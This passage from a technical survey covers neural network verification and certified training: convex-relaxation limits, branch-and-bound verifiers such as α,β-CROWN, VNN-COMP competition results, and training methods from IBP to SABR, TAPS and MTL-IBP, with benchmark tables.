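They compared the exact optimum of the relaxation with the results of existing relaxed verifiers and of PGD (projected gradient descent), an attack that takes many small harmful steps and returns to the permitted ball whenever a step leaves it. The exact optimum did not significantly narrow the gap between what PGD can break and what a verifier can prove. Better algorithms for the same relaxation would therefore have helped little, however much computing power they used.

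Weak attacks could have caused part of the gap, but the exact results on Wong and Kolter's digit network suggest that the verifiers caused more of it. However, that is only one small network, and its training had made it easy to certify.

The barrier also applies to a narrower class of methods than its name suggests. A triangle relates a neuron's output to a single number, the weighted sum of its inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a relaxation that also handles one neuron at a time but relates its output to the individual inputs, which excludes some combinations that the triangle allows. A fast verifier built on this relaxation proved more on a set of benchmark networks than the best possible triangle method could. The relaxation would not help in the two-neuron example, because each neuron there has only one input and the relaxation is the same as the triangle.

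That example needs a constraint on both neurons together. Requiring their outputs to be equal brings the answer to exactly 0. Such multi-neuron constraints can be very effective, but a large network has so many possible groups of neurons that a verifier can examine only some of them. Relaxing the whole network as tightly as possible would be as hard as the original verification problem.

### Branch and bound

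The most successful way past the barrier brings back the case splits of the exact solvers. It uses a fast relaxation to avoid most of them. Kaulen and colleagues, in their study of certified training, describe how this makes an incomplete verifier complete. The procedure is called branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound on the right class's lead, using a relaxation. If it is above zero for every rival, the property holds.
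2. Otherwise, search for an adversarial example. If there is one, the property is false.
3. If neither attempt succeeds, choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off.
4. Compute new bounds for each case, discard the cases that are now proved, and split the others again.

In the two-neuron example, one split is enough. If x is at most 0, both neurons output 0. If x is at least 0, both output x. The difference is 0 in both cases, and the triangles are no longer needed because neither neuron is unstable.

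The leading program of this kind is α,β-CROWN, from a team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois. The α part tunes the slopes, and the β part attaches an adjustable penalty to the condition each split adds, such as "this neuron's input is negative". Adjusting these penalties can tighten the bound without calling a linear-programming solver. Most of the calculations are matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can work on many cases at once. The program also adds cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude impossible combinations and can involve several neurons.

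*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a further addition that uses the results of splitting to shrink the remaining cases. The program's developers report that it more than halved both the size of the problem and the running time on some networks for control systems.

Verification can still take exponential time in the worst case. Each split can double the number of open cases, so a property that needs 20 splits along every path leads to about a million cases. One that needs 40 leads to about a trillion, which would take nearly 13 days to check at a million cases per second. Better bounds reduce the number of splits for typical problems, but because verification is NP-hard, researchers don't expect any method to keep that number small for every network.

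Two sets of test problems illustrate this. For the first, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables into small ReLU networks, much as Katz and colleagues had done in their hardness proof. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 100 of these problems, while two other established tools solved 59 and 18. Puzzles of this size are easy for programs designed for logic, so the result does not contradict the theory. The second set consists of ordinary networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more unstable ReLUs, which makes them harder to verify.

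### The annual competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. Each test case, or "instance", consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost and allow up to six hours for most sets of instances. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer incurs a 150-point penalty.

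At the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the instances concern tiny classifiers of sentences, with 128 hidden neurons each, but leaving these out would still put its share above 90%. The results differ much more between types of network:

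| Networks (2026) | Parameters | Input values | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
| Image generators with a distance check | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
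| Hard cases from certified training | six seven-layer networks | up to 12,288 | 6 minutes | 38 of 60 |

CIFAR-100 consists of small colour photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes. The 80% in the table is the share of instances solved, not a certified accuracy. The developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed this set of instances, left out pictures that plain CROWN can certify. They kept some that have adversarial examples, which count as solved when a tool finds one. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 64.5% of the instances for the same networks under the same time limit. The sample of pictures may have changed, but a rise of more than 15 percentage points in a year suggests real progress. The cases from certified training were also chosen to be difficult, and α,β-CROWN had already failed to solve three in ten of them within 1,000 seconds.

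Comparing α,β-CROWN with an entry called SuperSimple gives a rough measure of what branch and bound adds. SuperSimple runs an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without using branch and bound. On the ACAS Xu networks it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. Across the main track, SuperSimple proved 544 and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982, although SuperSimple had no graphics processor.

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. That is close to the hundreds of millions that DeepMind's researchers wrote of in 2019. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the 18 properties for VGG-16 let an attacker change only one pixel, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs stable, while others let the attacker change all 150,528 input values. The image generators in the table have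 up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Transformers, the design behind language models, are mostly small. The two image transformers in the competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters each and label only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

The verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. One set of instances contains adversarial examples that ordinary attacks rarely find, to catch tools that claim false proofs. In 2025 the organisers also found counterexamples that, because of rounding, broke a property on one type of hardware but not on another, and they tightened the rules the following year. They would like every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program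 can check.

Kohli and colleagues at DeepMind had hoped that AI would help with its own verification. Two researchers at Stony Brook University later had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, write a verifier called Vibecheck over two months. It was the runner-up in 2026, solving 3,108 instances, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, with no incorrect answers. Vibecheck combines mostly known techniques, so it is better evidence that AI can build verifiers quickly than that it can help verify what existing tools cannot.

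### Where such checking is useful

Exact checking works best for small networks with few inputs and a clear rule to satisfy, such as those in ACAS Xu. Properties that once took days to check now take less than two minutes each, and three tools solved all 186 in 2026. The rules are also useful to engineers because they test whether the network ever gives dangerous advice in a certain kind of encounter.

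The competition also covers controllers. One set of 12 instances involves control tasks with two to six quantities to track, such as position and speed. The property must hold in every state within wide limits, not only near recorded examples, and it requires, among other things, that a system in a safe state remain in one. Three tools solved all 12 instances. Other sets deal with the stability of a controller for a small drone, aircraft taxiing, and electricity grids.

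Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment maker, contributed networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. The properties to be checked include monotonicity, meaning that when an input moves in a certain direction, the estimate should move in the expected direction. The company expects regulators to demand such evidence before they approve machine learning in aircraft. Seven tools solved every instance in 2026. The networks are a realistic test for future equipment, but they are not evidence that an airline relies on the proofs.

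A proof about a controller is also only part of a proof about the machine it controls. The network's output changes the aircraft's position, which changes the next input, so a small error can build up over many steps. Some tools analyze the network together with a mathematical model of its surroundings. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, can check whether a simulated car keeps a safe distance over a period of time, the kind of requirement that Seshia and colleagues had proposed for self-driving cars. The reliability of the result depends on how accurately the model describes the car and the road.

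Networks that use camera images remain much harder to verify. One set of instances tests whether an indoor robot's classifier gives the same label when the camera moves, a more realistic threat than arbitrary changes to pixels. The leading tools solved nearly all of these instances in 2025, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, which is less than the camera moves when the robot rolls across a floor.

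## Training with interval bounds, 2018 to 2021

When a verifier fails to certify a robust network, developers can build a better verifier or train a network that is easier to verify. Wong and Kolter had trained networks to do well under their own relaxation. From 2018 to 2021, many of the best results, especially at larger radii, came from training with interval bound propagation (IBP), which is looser than the relaxations it outperformed but takes much less computation. This was unexpected, because the obvious next step after Wong and Kolter's work had been to train with tighter relaxations.

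### How interval bound propagation works

IBP computes an interval for every neuron, starting from the picture. An interval from l to u has a centre μ = (l + u)/2 and a half-width r = (u − l)/2. With an ℓ∞ radius of ε, each value in the picture is the centre of its own interval, and every half-width is ε. IBP then repeats two steps:

1. A layer of weighted sums, with weights W and constants b, turns the centres μ into Wμ + b. This is the calculation the network performs on an ordinary picture. The half-widths r become |W|r, where |W| is the same table of weights with every minus sign removed.
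2. A ReLU never turns a larger input into a smaller output, so IBP simply applies it to both ends. The interval from l to u becomes the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

The minus signs disappear in the first step because an attacker can move every input in its most harmful direction, so each input adds to the possible change in the sum.

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a − 3b − 0.5), with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The weighted sum has a centre of 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1 and a half-width of 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. It therefore lies between −0.6 and 0.4, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.4.

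These limits are exact for a single neuron whose inputs vary independently. They become inexact in later layers because IBP ignores the fact that neurons share inputs, as in the two-neuron example. But IBP needs only two matrix multiplications per layer, about as much computation as running the network twice.

At the last layer, bounding each class's score separately can understate the guaranteed lead of one class over another. Suppose the score for "panda" is 3h and the score for "gibbon" is 2h, where the hidden neuron h lies between 1 and 2. The separate bounds are at least 3 for "panda" and at most 4 for "gibbon", which would allow "panda" to lose by 1. Subtracting the scores first gives 3h − 2h = h, so "panda" always leads by at least 1. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, therefore merged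 this subtraction into the last layer and bounded the lead directly.

To train a network, they minimised a mixture of two errors:

L = κ·ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(ẑ, y)

Here y is the correct class and z is the network's scores for the unaltered picture. The worst-case scores ẑ combine the lower limit for the correct class with the upper limits for all the others. The function ℓ is cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training, which grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. No change within the radius can cause an error greater than ℓ(ẑ, y), so reducing that term lowers a guaranteed upper bound on the error. The mixing weight κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much ordinary accuracy counts.

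### Why training has to start gently

Before training, a network's weights are random and its interval bounds are almost useless. In 2021, Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculated how quickly the intervals widen. If each neuron in a layer has n inputs and the weights have an average absolute value of m, the weighted sum multiplies the average interval width by n·m. When the random weights are distributed symmetrically around zero, the ReLU then halves the average width, so each layer multiplies it by n·m/2.

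Interval widths grow faster from layer to layer than ordinary signals do, because widths can only add up, while the positive and negative terms in a signal partly cancel. Standard methods of choosing the initial weights rely on that cancellation. With one common method, a layer with n inputs widens the intervals by a factor of √n/4, or about 45 when n is 32,768.

Gowal and colleagues dealt with this by starting at κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. After a short warm-up, they gradually raised ε to its target and lowered κ, usually to 0.5. On CIFAR-10, this transition took half of the 100,000 training steps.

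Without the gradual increase in ε, training failed. At a radius of 0.4 on MNIST, no network exceeded 11.35% accuracy. That is exactly the share of ones among the test digits, so the best of these networks probably labelled every picture a one. When the intervals are very wide, a network can reduce its worst-case error by giving every picture the same label.

Leaving out the κ term does less harm. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained IBP networks with κ = 0 throughout and found that some failed to converge when ε rose quickly. With a long schedule, training worked but clean accuracy was lower. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network trained with κ = 0 had a clean accuracy of 40.6% and a certified accuracy of 28.8%. Lowering κ from 1 to 0.5 instead gave 51.0% and 27.3%, raising clean accuracy by about ten points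 and reducing certified accuracy by only 1.5.

### The results of 2018

Shi and colleagues credit Mirman, Gehr and Vechev with using intervals in training before Gowal and colleagues did. The earlier group's system, DiffAI, also appeared in 2018. It adapted abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing software that follows a whole set of possible values through a program instead of a single value. DiffAI could represent the set as a box of intervals or as a tighter, many-sided shape called a zonotope. Gowal and colleagues added the direct bound on the lead, the cross-entropy loss and the gradual schedule. The two groups' results are hard to compare because they scaled their images differently, but Gowal and colleagues confirmed with DiffAI's developers that the IBP results were significantly better.

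They trained networks of three sizes, the largest with 230,000 hidden neurons and 17 million parameters, and compared IBP with ordinary training, adversarial training and the method of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues. To avoid favouring any method by using its own bounds, they checked the trained networks with an exact mixed-integer solver, allowing ten minutes per image. If the solver ran out of time, they tried a linear relaxation, and counted the image as a failure if that was also inconclusive.

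An exact solver can also expose failures that attacks miss. In one case, the PGD attack ran 200 steps from each of ten random starting points without changing a network's label for a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search then found a change to the image, within the same radius, that made the network label the eight a two.

| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, IBP | Certified accuracy, IBP | Certified accuracy, Wong and colleagues' method |
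|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.4% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 92.0% | 73.1% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers), 0.01 | 94.9% | 85.2% | 62.4% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.3% | 70.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 83.3% | 49.5% | 32.0% | 20.8% |

IBP had a large advantage at large radii but almost none at small ones. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues had published a single network with a certified accuracy of 53.9%, which was better than IBP's, and their cascade had done even better.

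Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal and colleagues that the result at 8/255 had required an extra adversarial-training term in the loss. Without that term, certified accuracy was 27.1%. This was still well above the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' method, but barely above the 26.7% that an earlier DeepMind method had reached at a slightly smaller radius.

IBP's speed was a clearer advantage. On the smallest MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with Wong and colleagues' method. Gowal and colleagues could not run Wong's method on their largest network. They used the time they saved with IBP to train bigger networks and try more settings, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the intervals.

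Networks trained for certification were also much less accurate on unaltered pictures. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best published adversarially trained network labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and 47.0% under a 20-step attack. The corresponding figures for the large IBP network were 49.5% and 39.9%. Its certificates guaranteed that even stronger attacks within that limit would fail, but they covered only 32% of the pictures.

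### A first certificate on ImageNet

Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with all 1,000 classes. The network had 8 million parameters and 1.8 million hidden neurons, nearly eight times as many neurons as their largest CIFAR-10 network. The radius was 1/255, which lets each colour value change by at most one level.

| Training method, downscaled ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Certified accuracy |
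|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.2% | 0% | none |
| Adversarial | 48.5% | 30.0% | none |
| IBP | 16.0% | 9.1% | 6.1% |

The certified accuracy is far above the 0.1% that always giving the same answer would achieve. Gowal and colleagues believed theirs was the first network with such a certificate on any version of ImageNet. But the IBP network kept less than a third of the ordinary network's clean accuracy, and they conceded that its results "pale in comparison" with those of larger, non-robust models. An exact solver was too slow for a network this big, so the certified figure comes from interval bounds alone and may be too low.

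IBP therefore made certified training possible on networks much larger than exact verifiers could check at the time. It did well on handwritten digits but badly on photographs when judged by the second of the four tests, a useful certified radius at a tolerable loss of accuracy.

### Why loose bounds were enough

Earlier work on certified training had moved towards more precise bounds. DiffAI's developers had favoured zonotopes, and a DeepMind group had trained a second network to find better solutions to the dual problem. In the conference version, *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, Gowal and colleagues argued that a computationally demanding relaxation was not necessary, because bounds that are loose on an arbitrary network can become tight on a network trained to minimise them.

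They tested this by certifying the same trained networks twice, once with intervals alone and once with the exact solver:

| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Certified accuracy, intervals only | Certified accuracy, exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.6% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.1% | 50.0% |

The exact solver added at most half a point at the larger radii but almost six points at 2/255, where training does less to keep the network's intervals narrow.

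A network trained with intervals can still be hard to certify with other methods. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with IBP and certified it at a radius of 0.3 using three bounds. Intervals gave a certified accuracy of 89.3%, while the two supposedly tighter methods, CROWN and Wong and Kolter's bound, gave 34.7% and 2.2%.

CROWN's bounds are usually tighter than interval bounds, but not always. Suppose a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 9. CROWN uses the line y = x as its lower limit, which gives a lower bound of −1 on the output. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. In a network trained with IBP, small differences like this can evidently outweigh the advantage CROWN gets from tracking how neurons depend on the same inputs.

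### Making training more stable

IBP was still hard to use because a poorly chosen schedule could make training diverge or settle on a useless network. Zhang and colleagues proposed CROWN-IBP to give tighter bounds early in training. It first uses intervals to bound every hidden neuron, then applies CROWN once, working backwards from the output, to bound how far the correct class's score exceeds the others.

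Ordinary CROWN repeats the backward calculation for every hidden neuron, which makes it too slow for training large networks. CROWN-IBP does this calculation only for the final scores, so the amount of computation grows with the number of classes. That is manageable with the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but harder with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

The lead used in the loss is a weighted average of the two bounds:

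lead = (1 − β)·(interval bound) + β·(CROWN-IBP bound)

An average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. Zhang and colleagues started with β = 1 and reduced it to 0 as ε increased, so by the end they were training with intervals alone. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they kept β = 1 because it worked better.

On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP raised certified accuracy at 2/255 to 54.0%, compared with 44.8% for the paper's best IBP network, and clean accuracy was also higher. At 8/255, certified accuracy was 33.1% and clean accuracy was 46.0%. CROWN-IBP also certified 23.2% of images at 16/255, a radius at which nobody had previously published a certified result on CIFAR-10. It outperformed IBP across a range of smaller network designs and schedule lengths, so the improvement did not depend on one carefully tuned network.

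Training was still slow. A later version of CROWN-IBP made 2,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, and ε was still rising for 900 of them. Shi and colleagues tried to shorten training by removing two causes of instability. One was the widening of the intervals at the start. To prevent it, they drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. This makes the expected widening factor exactly 1 in a simple network.

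The other cause was that IBP training switches off too many neurons. If a ReLU's input is negative throughout the ball, its output is always 0 and its interval has no width, so switching neurons off is an easy way to tighten the bounds. But a neuron that always outputs 0 carries no information about the picture. To counter this, Shi and colleagues followed every layer with batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales the layer's values. During the warm-up, they also penalised exploding intervals and an imbalance between neurons that were always on and those that were always off.

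With these changes, 160 passes were enough to reach a certified accuracy of 35.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 photographs in 200 classes, 80 passes gave 17.6% at 1/255. Shi and colleagues report that training took 20 to 60 times less computation than the best previous methods on the same network design. Certified accuracy improved much less, and the best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 had risen by only three percentage points since 2018.

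### The paradox of certified training

CROWN-IBP had used tighter bounds for only part of training. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) examined the effect of using them throughout. They trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations and certified it at a radius of 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness on one ordinarily trained network by plotting the share of images it could certify as the radius grew and calculating the area under the curve.

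| Relaxation used for training | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox is a hybrid that uses intervals for unstable ReLUs and exact relationships everywhere else. It is provably tighter than IBP, so it certifies every picture that IBP certifies on any given network. Jovanović and colleagues proved a simple consequence. If training always found the best possible weights, a provably tighter relaxation could never give a lower certified accuracy. Training with hBox nevertheless came out three points behind IBP. The cause must therefore lie in how training searches for weights.

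Training repeatedly computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weights in the direction that reduces it. This works badly if the loss jumps, as it does with CROWN, which switches between two lower lines for each ReLU. If a neuron's input lies between −1 and 0.99, CROWN uses y = 0. If the upper end moves to 1.01, it uses y = x, and the lower limit on the output drops from 0 to −1. The slope of the loss just before the jump does not reflect this drop. hBox has a similar problem because it discards the link between a neuron's input and output as soon as the neuron becomes unstable.

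Wong and Kolter's bound has no jumps, but Jovanović and colleagues found that it is highly sensitive, meaning that the loss responds to changes in the weights in a strongly non-linear way. The slope it gives each unstable ReLU, u/(u − l), depends on the limits l and u, which in turn depend on the weights and slopes of earlier layers. A small training step can therefore affect the loss quite differently from how its gradient would suggest. IBP avoids both jumps and high sensitivity because it uses only addition, multiplication, absolute values, and ReLUs.

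Zhang and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that training with linear relaxations restricts the weights too much. When they trained a small network with Wong and colleagues' method, the weights in one layer stopped growing and then shrank slightly as ε passed about 0.2, while the certified error climbed. With CROWN-IBP the weights kept growing, and the certified error did not rise significantly. The two explanations are compatible, because a training procedure that cannot find better weights may instead narrow its bounds by making the weights smaller.

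### The price of tight intervals

Continuity and sensitivity help explain why IBP trains well, but not why its networks lose so much clean accuracy. Mao, Müller and colleagues studied this loss in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) by measuring a network's propagation tightness, which compares the narrowest possible output intervals with those IBP computes. A value of 1 means IBP is exact.

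Propagation tightness is easiest to follow in a network without ReLUs. Suppose one neuron computes a + b, another computes a − b, and the output is their sum. The output is always 2a, so changing each input by up to ε moves it by at most 2ε. IBP gives each neuron a half-width of 2ε and the output a half-width of 4ε, so the propagation tightness is 0.5. IBP's bound is loose because b reaches the output with a plus sign through one neuron and a minus sign through the other. In a network without ReLUs, IBP is exact only if every route from a given input to a given output has the same sign.

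Mao and colleagues found that IBP training raises propagation tightness, and that the conditions for exact bounds severely restrict the network. Networks ordinarily represent complicated patterns using routes whose effects cancel, so a network that must avoid such routes can represent less. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues had already noticed that many first-layer weights in their IBP networks were close to zero, and they concluded that IBP strongly limited what a network of a given size could do. Larger networks partly made up for this.

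### The case for tighter relaxations after 2021

Researchers reasonably expected tighter relaxations to improve training, because a loose bound exaggerates the worst-case error and so should waste training effort on attacks that cannot happen. The experiments showed that tightness was only one consideration, since a useful training bound must also be quick to compute and change smoothly with the weights. Jovanović and colleagues found that altering a relaxation to improve one of these three properties often damaged another.

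Tighter bounds could still help throughout training at small radii, as the CROWN-IBP result at 2/255 had shown. They were also useful for checking the finished network, since developers can certify a network with a different method from the one they used to train it.

Mao and colleagues found that high propagation tightness was neither necessary nor sufficient for high certified accuracy. This was another reason to look beyond pure IBP, since some of IBP's restrictions, and some of the resulting loss of clean accuracy, might be avoidable.

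## SABR, TAPS and the plateau of certified training, 2022 to 2026

From 2022, researchers got their best results in certified training by using a training loss that did not rely on valid bounds. The certificates were still sound, because a verifier checked the finished network. This raised both clean and certified accuracy at small radii, but certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 has hardly changed since 2021.

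### Giving up soundness during training

Adversarial training underestimates the worst-case error on an image, because an attack may miss the most harmful change, while IBP overestimates that error. In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) attribute the low clean accuracy of IBP networks to the overestimate, and the difficulty of certifying adversarially trained networks to the underestimate. An estimate between the two can be more accurate than either, but it no longer provides a guarantee.

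Researchers call this kind of training "unsound", but the word describes only the loss, not the certificates. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, explain that the change was motivated by better branch-and-bound verifiers, which could certify networks whose interval bounds were too loose to prove much. Balunović and Vechev had already combined attacks with relaxations in 2020, reaching a certified accuracy of 60.5% on CIFAR-10 at a small radius.

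### SABR: a small box around an attacked picture

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, proposed SABR, short for "small adversarial bounding regions". For a picture x and a radius ε, it works as follows:

1. Choose a ratio λ between 0 and 1, and set τ = λ·ε.
2. Run a PGD attack to find a harmful picture within the ball of radius ε.
3. Move that picture back towards x, only as far as needed for a box of half-width τ around it to fit inside the ball. Call the result x′.
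4. Propagate intervals from the box around x′, and use the resulting bound on the error as the training loss.

With λ = 1 the box fills the whole ball, and SABR is the same as IBP. As λ approaches 0 the box shrinks to a point, and SABR becomes adversarial training.

If ε is three grey levels and λ is 0.1, then τ is 0.3 grey levels. If the attack raised a value by the full three levels, step 3 reduces that increase to 2.7, and the box covers increases from 2.4 to 3. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a box with sides one-tenth as long as the ball's has 1/10³⁰⁷² of the ball's volume. The method depends on the attack to place this small box close to the worst case.

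Shrinking the box narrows the final intervals more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues found that most layers of weighted sums widened intervals by a factor of 10 to 100, whatever the size of the box. The effect of a ReLU, however, depends on the box's size. Suppose a neuron's input is centred on −1. If a small box gives the input a half-width of 0.5, it stays negative and the neuron is off, with an output of exactly 0. If a larger box gives it a half-width of 2, the input lies between −3 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 1. Müller and colleagues proved that when more neurons are off than on, as in trained networks, the average output width grows faster than the input width.

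Narrower intervals also change what the network learns. The loss depends mainly on a rival class's lead at the centre of the box plus the half-width of the interval around that lead. Training can reduce the lead by classifying the attacked picture better, or reduce the half-width by making the network less sensitive to its input. When the half-width is smaller, more of the training effort goes into accuracy.

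### TAPS and STAPS: intervals first, then an attack

TAPS starts from the whole ball but stops propagating intervals partway through the network. Its name stands for "training via adversarial propagation through subnetworks". Mao and colleagues split the network into an early and a late part, then proceed in three steps:

1. Propagate intervals through the early part, which gives a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each neuron at the split.
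2. Within these limits, run PGD on the late part to find the neuron values that most favour a rival class. Repeat this for each rival.
3. Combine the largest leads found into one loss.

If y is the correct class, z is the list of neuron values at the split and fᵢ(z) is the late part's score for class i, the loss is

L_TAPS = ln(1 + Σᵢ exp(max over z of [fᵢ(z) − f_y(z)])), summed over the rivals i.

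The intervals in the early part of the network overestimate the worst-case loss and the attack in the later part underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. Running a separate attack for each incorrect class matters because a single attack on the total loss can end at a point that the network still classifies correctly, even if it would misclassify another point within the bounds.

The early part affects the loss only through the limits l and u, and the result of an attack has no well-defined slope with respect to them. Without a slope, training cannot adjust the early weights. Mao and colleagues supplied an artificial one. For each neuron, the share of the gradient passed back to the lower limit is

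max(0, 1 − 2(z − l)/(u − l)).

If the attack ends at the lower limit, that limit receives the full gradient. If it ends a quarter of the way up, the lower limit receives half the gradient, and if it ends at the midpoint or above, the lower limit receives none. The same rule applies to the upper limit, measured from the top down.

The full loss is the product of L_TAPS and the ordinary IBP loss, so by the product rule each factor's gradient is weighted by the other factor. The TAPS gradient therefore gets little weight on images that intervals already come close to certifying, where the IBP loss is small, and more weight on harder images, where the IBP loss is large.

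On a small test network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst case was about one-sixth of IBP's, and TAPS reduced it further by a factor of five. Mao and colleagues combined the two methods in STAPS, which starts TAPS from SABR's small box.

### MTL-IBP: a weighted sum

A 2024 paper on "expressive losses", led by Alessandro De Palma, showed that neither small boxes nor split networks were necessary. One of its methods, MTL-IBP, simply adds the two standard losses:

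L = (1 − α)·L_attack + α·L_IBP

If an attack produces a loss of 0.8 on an image and the interval bounds give a loss of 60, the combined loss with α = 0.01 is about 1.4. The interval term still pushes the network towards narrow bounds, but it no longer outweighs the attack loss.

De Palma and colleagues define an expressive loss as one that moves continuously from the attack loss to the interval loss as α rises from 0 to 1. Expressive losses can combine the two in different ways, for example by multiplying them. Kaulen and colleagues compared three expressive losses, including MTL-IBP, and found similar results at 2/255 and almost the same results at 8/255. This suggests that being able to weaken the intervals by a chosen amount matters more than exactly how the two losses are combined.

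### Harder networks to certify

These methods shift much of the work from training to verification. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained networks with each method in one software library and checked them with verifiers of increasing strength. The table shows the networks' certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The complete verifier uses branch and bound, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

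| Training method | Intervals only | CROWN-IBP | Complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

In 2018, interval bounds alone certified most of the images that an exact solver could certify on an IBP network. They certify almost no images on the MTL-IBP network, even though it is the best of the five. One reason is that the MTL-IBP network has more unstable ReLUs, which a branch-and-bound verifier may have to split. On average, 1.53% to 3.42% of its neurons were unstable, compared with 0.97% to 1.26% in the IBP network.

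### A fairer comparison

By 2025, it was hard to tell how much of the reported progress was real. Researchers usually copied results for competing methods from older papers, which had used weaker verifiers and less carefully chosen settings. They also often trained each network three times and reported only the best result. Several programs applied batch normalisation incorrectly, and many published settings led to overfitting, where a network does much better on its training images than on new ones.

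CTBENCH corrected these problems, tuned every method and trained them all on the same seven-layer network, which has more than 10 million parameters. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
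| TAPS | 74.44% / 61.27% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 28.64% / 21.58% |
| STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 51.49% / 35.11% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 8.4 percentage points higher than IBP's, and its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered pictures it labels correctly, is 11 points higher. At 8/255, its certified accuracy is 0.13 points higher, or 13 of the 10,000 test pictures. When Mao, Balauca and Vechev trained each network three times, MTL-IBP averaged 35.23% and IBP 34.99%, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.28 points, so the difference may be chance. MTL-IBP's clean accuracy at this radius is almost six points higher than IBP's.

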